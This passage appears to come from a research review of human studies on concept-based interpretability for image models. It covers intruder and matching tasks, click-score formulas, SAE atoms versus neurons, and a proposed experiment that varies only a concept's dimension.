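### Right answers for the wrong reason

People can also find the right answer by ruling out the wrong one. In a common test, people see pictures that strongly activate a feature and others that hardly activate it, then choose which of two new pictures activates it strongly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strong examples with pictures from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about the feature. People still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, above the expected 50%, probably because they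 could eliminate the new picture that resembled the weak examples.

In an earlier study with informative examples, people scored 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for the ResNet and about 26 for the transformer, and Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. That reversal depends on how the scores are corrected. The largest possible gain over the baseline was 40 points for the ResNet and 46.4 for the transformer, and people achieved 57.5% and 56.9% of it, which is practically a tie. The experiment shows that the raw scores are inflated, but it doesn't settle which network is easier to understand.

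The matching task allows the same shortcut. Someone who recognises four of the five candidates and sees that none fits can choose the fifth without understanding it. Repeating the HU-MCD study with uninformative examples for the right concept would show how often this happens.

### Pointing, naming and feeling sure

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people can't answer by ruling out wrong options. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers and showed people the pictures that activate an atom most strongly, along with heatmaps and a synthetic picture that activates it. Some people then clicked where they thought the atom would be active in a new picture, while others described the atom in their own words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

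To score a click, the researchers compute p, the share of pixels in the heatmap that are no stronger than the clicked one, and p_μ, the same share for the heatmap's average value. Above the average, the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5(p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ)

and below it, s falls in proportion to p, from 0.5 to 0. If the average is stronger than 70% of the pixels and a person clicks on a pixel stronger than 85%, the score is 0.75.

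Random clicking doesn't generally score 0.5, which Colin and colleagues describe as the chance level. If the clicks are spread evenly over the picture, the expected score is 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which is 0.40 in this example. Atoms that are active in a small area are therefore at the greatest disadvantage on this scale, since their p_μ tends to be high.

On a scale of 0 to 100, the median click score was 86 for ViT-B, a transformer trained on labelled pictures. It was 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71 for DINOv2. Models scored higher when their atoms were active in smaller, better-defined areas (rank correlation 0.91). The scale puts such atoms at a disadvantage, so the scoring is unlikely to have created this pattern, though a correlation across six models is only suggestive. The pattern may also explain HU-MCD's success, since a cut-out segment gives people a definite place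 to look, whatever the concept's dimension.

People reported the most confidence about DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score. Similarly, the ICE study had found that, with the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, people were right roughly twice as often with NMF as with PCA, but just as confident with either. We should therefore treat people's claims to understand a concept as weak evidence that they do.

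Several studies still rely on such judgements. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students spent about two hours each rating SAE features and neurons as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. *FaCT* (2025) used a survey with 38 complete responses to test whether heatmaps affect how people judge a concept. The survey showed a concept's ten strongest pictures with heatmaps in half of the comparison and without them in the other half, and nobody saw both versions. This is a good way to study a display because everything else about the concept stays the same.

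Other studies let people say they see no pattern. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), 20 people per concept chose phrases from a fixed list or answered "none of them", and the researchers measured how often pairs of people chose exactly the same phrase. A fixed list makes answers easy to compare, but Zhang and colleagues avoided one because it can make a concept look clearer than it is. People who are unsure tend to choose the closest phrase. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) combines all three kinds of task. Its 72 participants found intruders, matched pictures to concepts, and named concepts in their own words or wrote "no pattern".

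### Are dictionary directions easier than neurons?

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with directions from CRAFT. It used the same networks, pool of pictures and display for both, so it came close to isolating the effect of how a concept is represented. The 481 participants gave 16,835 responses.

For each of 80 neurons in a network, the researchers took the 300 pictures that activated it most and used CRAFT to find ten directions in the same layer. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest in those pictures. One group of participants saw examples for the neurons, and another saw examples for the matching directions. In each trial, people compared nine strong examples with nine contrasting ones and chose which of two new pictures matched the strong examples.

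People did consistently better with the directions, especially in deeper layers. This supports the idea that individual neurons often mix unrelated patterns, but part of the advantage comes from how the directions were selected. If a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, the chosen direction may cover only the dogs, and it will look more coherent partly because it leaves out the cars. The comparison measures how clear each direction is, so it doesn't show how much of the neuron's behaviour a person now understands.

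The same problem would affect a comparison between directions and subspaces. A direction can look clearer than a subspace just because it covers less, so a fair test has to keep the coverage equal.

### Can people predict what the model will do?

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a model's output, using a benchmark that some of the same researchers had developed for heatmaps. People study a few pictures, along with the model's predictions and explanations of those predictions, then predict the model's output on new pictures. A useful explanation should help them notice rules that also hold for the new pictures.

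CRAFT helped people make significantly better predictions in two of the three scenarios. This result is better evidence of understanding than a matching score, because people had to apply what they had learned about the model. But Fel and colleagues compared CRAFT with heatmap methods, so the result doesn't show whether single directions work better than subspaces.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tests recognition and prediction separately for text concepts. One group of 42 people tried to spot items that didn't belong to a concept and rated how clear and relevant each concept was. Another group of 24 predicted the model's output.

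The number of concepts in an explanation also matters. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) describes a study that showed participants explanations with different numbers of concepts. The study's interface draws on HIVE, a framework for testing visual explanations on people. Multi-dimensional methods may keep the number of concepts low, but this only helps if one large concept is easier to use than several small ones.

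Some recent studies let people explore a model freely. *ConceptViz* had 12 participants, all computer science students who had worked on language models. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent two hours learning and using a tool for examining text classifiers, and looked for features linked to a classifier's mistakes. Free exploration resembles how researchers work, but the results depend on the design of the tool and the skill of the user as well as the quality of the features.

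### An experiment that varies only the dimension

None of these studies changes the dimension of a concept while keeping everything else the same. We could do this by showing two groups of people the same pictures, grouped in different ways.

Suppose patching experiments have linked a three-dimensional subspace to a model's output. We choose three directions that span the subspace and pick four regions of pictures for each direction, two from each end. We show one group of people all twelve regions as a single concept. We show another group the same regions, with the same outlines, as three concepts with four regions each. The completeness score is the same for both presentations because the three directions span the whole subspace.

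We can rotate the axes of a subspace freely, so it matters which directions we test. If we used only PCA's axes, single directions would probably be at a disadvantage, because people did poorly with PCA in the ICE study. We should try several sets of axes, including one that puts as many activations as possible close to a single axis. Comparing these with a random set would show how much a good choice helps.

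Both groups would then answer the same three kinds of question, with exactly one choice allowed for each:

1. Which of five new regions belongs to the subspace? The wrong options should come from the same class, and some should look similar to the right one.
2. Which of two reference regions is a new region closer to within the subspace?
3. If we move the activation from one position to another, will the score for the class rise or fall?

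A matching question alone would not test whether people understand what a subspace adds, because they can answer it without noticing what varies inside the concept. The question about positions would work better with a concept whose values we can set, such as the angle of a curve or the height of the sun in a rendered scene.

A control group should see regions with middling activations instead of the twelve examples, as in Colin and colleagues' experiment. Its score would show how well people can do through elimination and general knowledge alone. Each person should see only one version of a concept, so that they can't use what they learned from it to answer questions about the other version. Another group could see the twelve regions arranged by position, to test whether a better display makes the single concept easier to use.

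To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, say, 70% and 60% correct, a study needs about 350 independent answers per group. With 205 answers per method, as in the HU-MCD study, the difference must be about 13 points for the same chance of detecting it. Answers about the same concept aren't independent, so testing many concepts a few times each is better than testing a few concepts many times. In a pilot for their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues found that adding features made a model's averages more stable than repeating questions about the same features did.

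Repeating the experiment with larger subspaces would show how many dimensions people can handle. MCD's subspaces in a ResNet-50 have 44 dimensions on average, so twelve examples couldn't include one from each direction. People might do better with the separate directions at that size, even if the model uses the subspace as a unit.
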